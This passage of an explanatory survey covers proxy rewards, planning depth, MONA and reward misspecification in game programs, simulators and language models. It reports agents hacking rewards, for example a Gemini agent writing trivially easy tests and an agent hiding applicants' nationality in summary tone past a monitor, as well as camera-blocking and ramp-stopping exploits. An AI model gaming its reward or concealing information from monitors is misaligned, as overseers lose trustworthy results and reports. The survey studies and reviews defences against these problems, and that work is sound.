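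In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They trained KataGo on positions built to contain the weakness, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and replaced the network with one of a different design. Some of these changes stopped the original attack, but new attackers trained against each defended program could still beat it. Most of the reliable new attacks were versions of the ring. The weakness therefore doesn't come from one particular network, and a program can learn to recognise many examples of it without learning the general rule.

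### Nim and the limits of learning from self-play

KataGo evaluates most Go positions extremely well but has a blind spot. In some other games, programs trained the same way hardly learn to evaluate positions at all. Ars Technica describes a paper in the journal *Machine Learning* that identifies a category of such games, with Nim as its example. In Nim, the player left without a legal move loses.

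Bei Zhou and Søren Riis, who had been studying the problem since 2022, found that programs modelled on AlphaZero could learn Nim on small boards, but that learning slowed dramatically as the boards grew. They attributed this to how little a player can infer about a whole Nim position from one part of it. A good chess player can usually still guess who is winning when a few squares are covered. But suppose a Nim player sees piles of three and four matches, and a third pile is hidden. With perfect play, the player to move loses if the hidden pile has seven matches and wins if it has any other number.

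A network trained on examples learns features that tend to go with winning, such as extra material in chess, but Nim has hardly any such features. To tell who is winning in Nim, you write the pile sizes in binary and check whether every column has an even number of ones. The result depends on all the piles together, and removing a single match can change it.

Search doesn't make up for this, because Nim also leaves as little room for error as the worst of Nguyen and Ramanujan's games. With piles of three, four and five matches, the player to move has 12 legal moves, and the only winning one is to take two matches from the pile of three. In their terms, this position has a critical rate of 1. A program that can't tell won positions from lost ones learns little from comparing thousands of them.

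That position has only 12 matches, so a 12-ply search always reaches the end of the game and plays perfectly, even with a useless evaluation function. With 49 matches, there are 49 possible first moves and a game can last 49 plies, so the search usually has to stop early and rely on the network.

Searching deeper can make up for a poor evaluation function if the function's errors vary and most positions resemble their neighbours, as they do in most of chess. It can also help by reaching a result that the rules decide, such as the last square in Pearl's game, the capture of the ring in Go or the last match in Nim. Extra depth does not correct the evaluation if the search still stops short of any such result and the function makes the same error at every leaf.

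## Rewards written for a planner that sees only a few steps

The chess programs described so far count pieces to estimate who will win. A designer could instead make captures the goal, giving the program points for every capture and nothing for winning. The two kinds of program can play identically when they look only a few moves ahead but differently when they look further.

Suppose a program has to choose between two lines of play, and its first move settles which one follows. Line A captures 3 points of material on the program's first move and wins the game on its third. Line B captures 1, 1 and 9 points on the program's first three moves and ends in a draw on the third. One version adds up its captures. The other is designed to win, so it scores a win as 100 and a draw as 0, and counts material only if its search stops before the game ends.

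| Own moves searched | Captures as the goal | Choice | Material as an estimate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 3, B 1 | A | A 3, B 1 | A |
| 2 | A 3, B 2 | A | A 3, B 2 | A |
| 3 | A 3, B 11 | B | A 100, B 0 | A |

With captures as the goal, the program wins at depths one and two but only draws at depth three. The deeper search correctly finds that line B captures more. A designer who tested the program only at depth two would see it win and have no reason to suspect a problem with the goal.

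A program's reward is the points it is built to collect. Here the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, is for winning. Points for captures are a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for the true reward.

### Why an estimate cancels out

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, give a formal account of the difference. Let $s_t$ be the position after $t$ moves, $r_t$ the true reward for the next move, and $L(s)$ the estimate for position $s$. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A search of $H$ moves with an estimate at the leaf gives a line of play the value

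$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H L(s_H)$$

Now remove the estimate from the leaf, and instead change the reward for every move to $r_t + \gamma L(s_{t+1}) - L(s_t)$. The program gains the estimate for the position it enters and gives up the estimate for the position it leaves. Over three moves with $\gamma = 1$, the added terms are

$$[L(s_1)-L(s_0)] + [L(s_2)-L(s_1)] + [L(s_3)-L(s_2)] = L(s_3)-L(s_0)$$

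Every estimate in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The same happens for any number of moves and any discount factor:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma L(s_{t+1})-L(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^t L(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t L(s_t)$$

$$= \sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^H L(s_H) - L(s_0)$$

This is the value from the ordinary search minus $L(s_0)$. All lines start from the same position, so subtracting $L(s_0)$ doesn't change which one is best.

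In the chess example, $L$ is the material won so far. It is 0 once the game is over, because the rules have then settled the result. The rewards for each move are:

| Move | Line A, captures | Line A, cancelling form | Line B, captures | Line B, cancelling form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 − 3 = 97 | 9 | 0 − 2 = −2 |
| Total | 3 | 100 | 11 | 0 |

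The two rewards are the same for the first two moves. On the third, the cancelling form replaces the points already given for material with points for the result. If captures are the goal, the program keeps its points for material when the game ends, so they can outweigh a win.

A reward of the cancelling form is called potential-based. It never changes which behaviour is best for a planner without limits, but it can change what a limited planner does.

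Other rewards don't cancel in this way. Sorg and colleagues prove this by comparing two routes from one position to another that pass through different positions. A potential-based reward adds the same total on both routes, but a general reward can add more on one than on the other, as when a chess program gets a point every time it gives check.

An agent (a program that acts in some environment) can also collect a general reward by going in circles. In a 1998 experiment by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle got a reward for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination without arriving. If it had also lost the same amount for moving away, each circle would have added nothing to its total reward.

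### The best reward for a limited planner

Although the cancelling form is safer, a designer may have a good reason to use some other reward. Sorg and colleagues call the choice the optimal reward problem. The designer has a true reward $R_O$ and an agent $G$ with fixed limits, for example on how far ahead it can search. The task is to find the reward $R$ that makes this agent do best by the designer's standard in an environment $M$:

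$$R^* = \arg\max_{R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{R_O}(h)\;\big|\;G(U_R),\,M\,\big]$$

Here $h$ is everything that happens when the agent plans with $R$, and $U$ is the sum of the rewards in $h$. The agent's limits are part of the problem, so changing them can change which $R$ is best.

The chess example has this property. Count a win as 1 point and a draw as half a point for the designer, and suppose that the program tosses a coin when the two lines look equally good:

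| Own moves searched | Reward for winning only | Reward for captures only | Reward for winning, material as estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

A program that searches only one or two moves ahead doesn't reach the end of the game, so a reward for winning gives it no reason to prefer one move over another. A reward for captures works better than a reward for winning at these depths, but worse at depth three.

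In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested how much a tailored reward can help. A simulated bird looked for worms in a 3-by-3 grid of dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The true reward was one point per worm, and the bird sometimes had to plan eight steps ahead to reach the next worm. If it couldn't plan that far, it often saw no reward and moved at random.

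The researchers added a bonus for actions that the bird had not recently taken in its current location, and tuned the weights separately for each planning depth from 0 to 9. The bonus made no difference at depth 0, where the bird always moved at random. From depth 8, the true reward was already ideal. At depths 1 to 7, the tailored reward helped a great deal, and in some cases it helped at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

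In a second experiment the bird could plan as far as it liked but could see a worm only when standing on it. These were the results per 10,000 steps:

| Bird | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Plans with the true reward | 0.09 |
| Plans with the tailored reward | 745 |
| Also keeps track of where a worm could be | 1,153 |

The best reward gave exploring nearly seven times as much weight as eating. A designer reading those weights could easily think the bird's purpose was to explore.

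The 2011 experiments compared tailored rewards with leaf estimates. An agent had to cross a 5-by-5 maze with eight pits that sent it back to the start. In one version, 20% of moves went astray, so the planner sampled two possible outcomes of each action. In another, moves never failed, and the planner was UCT, the common version of Monte Carlo tree search, which sampled 100 sequences of moves.

With only the true reward, both planners did better when they searched deeper. When the leaf estimate was the exact value of the position, the sampling planner did better at depth 1 than at depth 3, and UCT also did worse at depth 15 than at depth 5. The exact values already accounted for everything beyond the leaf, so searching deeper only added sampling errors. A general reward applies to every step, so it can partly offset errors made higher up the tree, which a leaf estimate can't correct. The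 tailored rewards led to nearly ideal behaviour at every depth tested.

When a planner examines every possible outcome, no reward does better than an exact leaf estimate. General rewards help when the planner makes other errors.

These experiments relied on measuring the true reward. Sorg and colleagues tested rewards in the environment and kept adjusting them according to how many worms the bird ate or how often the agent crossed the maze. Designers can do the same when a program's search depth increases, if they can still measure the true reward. A designer who knows only the proxy reward can't tell that it needs to change.

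### A short horizon when the model is wrong

Planning further ahead can hurt performance even when the reward is correct. A chess program can compute exactly which position each move leads to, but many agents have to learn a model of their actions' effects from experience. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that an agent with a learned model can do better by looking fewer steps ahead.

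The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the planning horizon, which is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A value of 0.5 means looking about 2 steps ahead, and 0.99 means about 100. The task's own discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, determines how much later rewards count when the agent is evaluated, but the agent may plan with a smaller one.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the benefit to less overfitting. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. At $\gamma = 0$, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so if there are no ties, only one policy can be best. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be best, depending on how the world works. With 10 situations and 2 actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 could be best at a high enough $\gamma$, unless every situation offers the same top reward. With little data, some of these policies will look good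 only because of chance errors in the model.

The loss from planning with the learned model has, with probability $1-\delta$, the upper limit

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} \;+\; \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $n$ the number of observations of each action in each situation, $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of situations and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ the number of policies that could be best. The first term is the cost of being short-sighted, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the cost of trusting a faulty model. It rises with $\gamma$ and shrinks as the agent collects more data.

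The formula is too loose to pick a horizon in practice. With $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the first term alone is 98 times the largest reward, and no policy could lose more than 100 times that reward. The experiments are better evidence. In 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 situations each and a true discount factor of 0.99, the best discount factor for planning averaged no more than about 0.65, or roughly three steps ahead, and it rose as the agent got more data.

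UCT behaved the same way in RockSample, a standard test in which a simulated rover looks for valuable rocks. The model was accurate, but UCT could sample only a limited number of lines. A medium search depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) found that a short horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't see everything that matters. The best horizon can also vary within one problem. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), Xiao and colleagues let an agent plan further where its model was more accurate, and it learned more efficiently as a result.

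More data would eventually make long planning safe in all of these cases, but it wouldn't fix a wrong reward. A perfect model of chess lets the program that aims for captures find the line that captures the most, even though that line only leads to a draw.

### Means mistaken for ends

Captures are normally a means to winning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much harm a slight confusion between means and ends can do. Their example has three states. In the waiting state, the agent earns nothing, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$. When it succeeds, it reaches a stepping stone, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward $M$ and returns to the waiting state.

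Take $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, numbers chosen here for easy arithmetic. One round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step on the stepping stone, because passing through it is useful. Each such step then gives a reward of 2 instead of −1. A full round now earns 102 points in 102 steps, or 1 point per step, while staying on the stepping stone earns 2 per step. An agent that maximises this proxy reward never goes on to the goal, so its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

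In the same example, the proxy can work for one planner and fail for another that looks just one step further. Suppose the agent adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and plans again after each step. The table gives its true reward per step. In the last column, the agent gets the bonus of 3 when it arrives at the stepping stone and loses it when it leaves, as in the cancelling form.

| Steps searched | True reward | Bonus for every step on the stepping stone | Bonus returned on leaving |
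|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 or more | 0.97 | −1 | 0.97 |

With the true reward and one step of search, the agent sees only the penalty for moving to the stepping stone and never leaves the waiting state. The bonus for every step solves this problem. Once the agent reaches the stepping stone, the goal's 100 points outweigh the 2 points for staying, so it moves on.

With two steps of search, the agent finds that it can collect 2 points now and 100 on the next step, for a total of 102. Going to the goal immediately would bring only 100, so it stays for one more step. The calculation is the same after that step, so the agent keeps putting off the goal forever. If it has to return the bonus when it leaves, it gains nothing by staying.

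Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about this example. Let $r$ be the true reward and $V_*$ the value of each state, which measures the future reward to expect from it. A proxy $\hat r$ confuses the two if, apart from its scale and starting point, it is a mixture:

$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

However small the share $\beta$ is, the agent ends up staying on the stepping stone if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

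This confusion can arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices. In a common method, people compare two short pieces of behaviour, and the program looks for a reward that explains their choices. The method assumes that people judge only what happens in each piece. But people may also prefer a piece because of what it is likely to lead to, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them for their health. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way and compare single steps, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant, even with unlimited data.

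Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw something like this in 2018, when they used learned rewards to train agents to play Atari games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung.

Marklund and colleagues argue that rewarding intermediate steps can do harm, even if it leads the agent along the path a person would take, when two conditions hold. The agent can't return often to the states that are really rewarding, and it can return often to states that are useful but unrewarding in themselves. Their hypothetical example is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that is rewarded partly for getting patients to resist a compulsion for a minute. A cured patient would bring no further reward, so the therapist might never move on to longer exercises.

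A company would probably notice and correct that problem. Marklund and colleagues reply that the system might then settle on another intermediate step, and they would prefer a method that doesn't depend on catching each failure. They note that the theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and they expect learned rewards in practice to be less tidy than the mixture in their definition.

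### Limiting how far ahead training looks

If a reward fails only when an agent plans far enough ahead, a designer could keep the agent short-sighted, but that alone would also prevent it from learning most long tasks. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines a short horizon with an overseer who judges whether each step is likely to be useful later.

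They work with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial and error to act in ways that bring a high total reward. Normally, a reward at the end of a task also reinforces the earlier steps that led to it. In MONA, each step is reinforced only by its own immediate reward $r^I$ and the overseer's approval $r^A$:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_\pi \big(r^I(s_i,\pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big)$$

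The formula has the same structure as a one-move search whose leaf estimate comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the exact future value under ideal play, MONA learns ideal behaviour. If it equals the future value under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward in a way that does badly on the true reward, and it is multi-step when getting the high reward takes at least two steps together. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments.

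In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests that its code could pass. MONA used the same rewards, but passing the tests did not reinforce the agent's earlier choice of tests. The MONA agent got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

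In the second environment, the same model summarised a loan application and then used its summary to decide on the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision in 70% of cases and nationality matched it every time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to describe the same finances more favourably for Welsh applicants than for English ones. The monitor did not flag this, and the agent scored higher than was possible without using nationality. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score barely changed, and was about the best possible without using nationality.

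The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task after the first box, but the agent can block its view with a box and then push both into the hole. The point for a second box offsets the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so blocking the camera increases the agent's total reward whenever it has time to push in both boxes.

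*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the released data for an agent that was a small neural network. Ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, reward hacking fell to 0% and the intended behaviour rose to 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon between these two extremes. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera. When they added errors to the overseer's judgement, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task. Even with large errors, some horizon in between gave good results without reward hacking.

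### What the short horizon costs and where it fails

MONA limits the agent to plans that the overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go, rejecting such moves would only make the program weaker, because the rules determine who won. When the reward may be wrong, a plan that baffles the overseer could be brilliant or could merely score well, and the overseer can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and didn't recommend it for the systems that existed when they published it.

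The overseer's approval also must not depend on what happens afterwards. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, and the copy responded to these signals. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues have proposed the opposite, showing overseers the simulated outcome of an AI's advice to keep them from rewarding flattery. Farquhar and colleagues reply that judging by outcomes brings back multi-step reward hacking, and that flattery needs a different remedy because it takes only one step.

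MONA doesn't prevent other one-step reward hacks either. In the programming environment, an agent could still write code that recognises the expected tests and returns the stored answers. It also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, but admit that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be for a very capable system.

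In 2020, Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection, that a system trained with a short horizon may still learn to pursue long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues accept this. Their method removes the training incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that none occurs. They also show that an agent with a shorter horizon doesn't always collect less reward. In their small example, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

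The language-model experiments are also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at the programming problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected what it learned. In the loan environment, they once accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality. The agent still hid the information in the tone of the summary, probably because the original model tended not to mention nationality, so the monitor may have done little to cause the concealment.

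It isn't yet clear how well MONA works when the overseer is imperfect in realistic ways. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy already known to be good. Heath replaced that policy with simple statistical models trained on examples of intended behaviour and reward hacking. With the best version, the agent never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath notes that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to cheat. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. With longer training, it might learn the task or start blocking the camera.

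## Simulated agents whose reward fails once they become more capable

The chess program that collected captures won when it looked two moves ahead but only drew when it looked three. Agents that learn by trial and error can also do worse as they become more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of different strengths on flawed rewards, then scored them on the true reward, which the agents never saw.

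They used four simulators. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID simulator, it raises or lowers social distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, and sees test results but not the true number of infections. The third simulator has the agent give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the fourth is the Atari game *Riverraid*, in which it flies a plane over a river. Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards for these tasks and trained neural networks of different sizes on them:

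| Simulator | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | rewards average speed instead of short journeys | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID | penalises harm to health too little | no | no |
| COVID | leaves out political cost | yes | yes |
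| *Riverraid* | gives smooth movement too little weight | no | no |
| *Riverraid* | penalises shooting | no | no |
| Glucose | counts health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

Five of the nine proxies led to reward hacking. In four of them, at a certain network size, the true reward dropped sharply and the agent began to behave differently, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

### The car that stopped merging

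The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp. The true reward favours short journeys, and the proxy replaces journey time with the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so the highway traffic no longer had to slow down. Because that traffic far outnumbered the stopped cars, the average speed rose. But the average journey took much longer because the cars on the ramp stayed there.

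As an invented example, suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with 1,800 metres to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 cars travel at 18 metres a second. If it stops, the other 19 travel at 20 metres a second.

| Car on the ramp | Average speed | Average journey time |
|---|---|---|
| merges | 18 m/s | 100 s |
| stops for 500 seconds, when the simulation ends | 19 m/s | 110.5 s |
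| stops for 1,000 seconds, when the simulation ends | 19 m/s | 135.5 s |

The stopped car lowers the average speed by the same amount however long it waits, but its journey time keeps growing.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later trained agents on the same kind of traffic task and found the same behaviour. Their true reward was the negative of total commute time. An agent trained on a proxy, average speed, scored −57,380, about 25 times worse than the −2,280 scored by a standard model of human driving. An agent trained on the true reward scored −930. Because they compared training methods rather than network sizes, their result confirms the exploit but does not show that it appears suddenly.

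The COVID and glucose results are less clear-cut because they depend on accepting the researchers' choice of true reward. In the COVID simulator, larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They did badly only because the true reward also included a political penalty for imposing rules before many people were visibly ill. In the glucose simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced a hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, but many patients would probably prefer it.

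### Other ways to make an agent more capable

Pan and colleagues mainly measured capability by network size, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Because a larger network isn't always a more capable agent, they also tried three other measures, each in one simulator.

When the *Riverraid* agent trained for longer, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. This proxy gives smooth movement too little weight, and the table lists it as harmless. A proxy can evidently pass a test with larger networks and still fail with longer training.

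In the traffic simulator, the researchers let the agent control its acceleration more finely by rounding its choices less. In the COVID simulator, they gave the agent better information by testing more people at random. The true reward fell in both simulators, though only slightly in the COVID one, and the proxy hardly changed in either. These results fit less well with the idea that a capable agent sacrifices the true reward to get more of the proxy.

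Greater skill didn't always do harm. The shooting-penalty proxy in *Riverraid* rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless and safe at the start of the level.

### Why the reward looks sound at first

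An exploit does no harm until an agent is skilled enough to find and carry it out. Until then, the agent raises its proxy reward mostly by doing things the designer wants, such as merging smoothly, so the proxy looks good in tests on weaker agents. Checking whether the proxy correlates with the true reward may not reveal the problem either, because the two were positively correlated in most of Pan and colleagues' tasks, even in agents that were hacking the reward. The correlation was negative only in the highway merge task.

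Braking is easy, so the larger networks' advantage was probably that they learned it increased their reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) shows the importance of discovery more directly. Language models played ten games of the word puzzle *Wordle* in a row, remembering earlier games, in a version with an exploit that involved the hidden solution. Two of the five models never used the exploit. The others often needed several games to discover it, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

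This resembles a chess trap. A level-5 trap is on the board whatever the program's search depth, but minimax detects it only when it searches six plies ahead. Similarly, blocking the ramp always earned a high proxy reward, but only the larger networks learned to do it.

The similarity to game search doesn't help to predict when the change will come. Pan and colleagues' agents learned rules for acting instead of searching a tree of moves, so there is no equivalent of counting plies to work out how large a network must be to find an exploit. The researchers also tested a limited number of network sizes, so a drop that looks sudden on their graphs could be gradual between two neighbouring points. The effects differ too. A chess program that detects a trap plays better because the rules determine who won, whereas the traffic agent got worse by the designer's standard when it found the exploit,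 and nothing in its reward corrected it.

### Trying to detect the change

Because the true reward is often hard to observe, Pan and colleagues proposed a test called Polynomaly. A detector gets one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must decide whether another policy is problematic. Their own detectors measured the Jensen–Shannon or Hellinger distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the same situations, then took either the average over time or the range.

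Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Jensen–Shannon, average | Hellinger, average | Hellinger, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured on part of the road | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of journey time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
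| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, no political cost | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task, and someone who doesn't know how a policy might fail can't tell which detector to use. The scores are also imprecise, because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. The first task had seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so a score of 81.0% means the detector ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly.

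Laidlaw and colleagues explain that comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted reference policy can miss a failure, because small differences add up over a long task. An agent that gives slightly less insulin each time acts much like the reference policy, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. They therefore compared how often each policy reaches each situation, and penalised differences during training. In their glucose task, where the proxy favoured low cost and the true reward was the patient's health, this raised the true reward from −72,600 for the reference policy to −47,600. The best penalty on actions gave no improvement. In the traffic task, both kinds of penalty worked about equally well.

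### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could rule out such failures in advance. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the proxy reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_2(\pi)$ the true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies for which

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

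so that switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot's only options for each room are to clean it or not, because any set of rooms this proxy ranks above another is worth at least as much to the owner.

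The proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and no other room, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom with probability 0.5. The first policy scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the second, 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If the agent can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy is safe only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The potential-based rewards described earlier are safe because they leave the ranking unchanged. Considering only policies that do well on the proxy doesn't change the result. But if the agent has a finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, a safe proxy outside these two cases always exists.

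Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if a single bad pair of policies exists, even if training would never lead from one to the other. Laidlaw and colleagues consider this too restrictive to be useful. They call something reward hacking only when optimising a proxy makes the agent do worse on the true reward than a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving.

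### When to stop training

Even a hackable proxy may be useful up to a point. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised thousands of randomly generated proxies in small artificial environments. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward rose at first and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

Their explanation is geometric, and a simple example shows how it works. An agent has three hours to divide between two jobs. The proxy pays 2 points an hour for job X and 1 for job Y, while the true reward pays 1 for X and 2 for Y. The agent starts with no work and always changes its plan in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, so it adds two hours of X for every hour of Y. After that it has no time left, and can raise the proxy only by moving time from Y to X:

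| Hours on X | Hours on Y | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The true reward starts to fall when the agent reaches the limit on its time. Karwowski and colleagues show that policies in general have such limits, and that the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

They also derived a rule for stopping in time. It requires an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the two rewards, treated as directions. Training should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

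$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R_1\|$$

where $\eta_i$ records how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and $\|R_1\|$ is the size of the proxy reward, leaving out any part that doesn't affect how it ranks policies. The left side is the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in behaviour. In the example, $\sin\theta$ is 0.6 and the threshold is 1.34. The gain is 2.24 until the time runs out and 0.71 afterwards, so the rule stops the agent at a true reward of 4.

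The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it can stop the agent too early. Suppose the true reward in the example were 2.2 points for X and −0.4 for Y, which is just as far from the proxy in the other direction. Continuing would then have raised the true reward from 4 to 6.6, but the rule would still have stopped the agent, because it guards against the worst case. On average, the rule reduced the true reward by between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. A designer also has to know roughly how wrong the proxy is.

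Karwowski and colleagues found that short-sighted agents suffered smaller falls, which fits the results from MONA. But the effect was slight, and the discount factor explained at most about 1% of the variation.

### Repairs and counterexamples

Several later studies used the simulators from 2022 to test remedies. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, again found cars blocking the ramp. Their method collects judgments of whether the agent's behaviour or a reference policy's is better, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy. It did at least as well as every alternative they tried, though the judgments came from a simulation based on the true reward, not from people. In the glucose task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026),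 in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead trained agents to do well under the worst true reward with a given correlation to the proxy. Their agents did better in the worst case than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

Recent work on language models suggests that more capable agents don't always hack their rewards more. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes small models that learned to solve problems properly during training but later went back to cheating, because proper solutions earned too little reward. On easier problems, the model that was worse at solving them still went back to cheating, but the better one did not.

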